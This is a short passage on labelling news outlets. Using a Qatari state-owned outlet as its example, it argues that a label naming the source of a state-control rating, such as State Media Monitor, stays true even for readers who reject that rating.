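A label can reduce the problem by naming the source of the rating as well as the source of the article. "Controlled by the Qatari government" presents a disputed judgement as fact. "Owned by the Qatari state; rated state-controlled by State Media Monitor in 2025" is still true if the reader rejects the rating, and a second, conflicting rating can be added to it.
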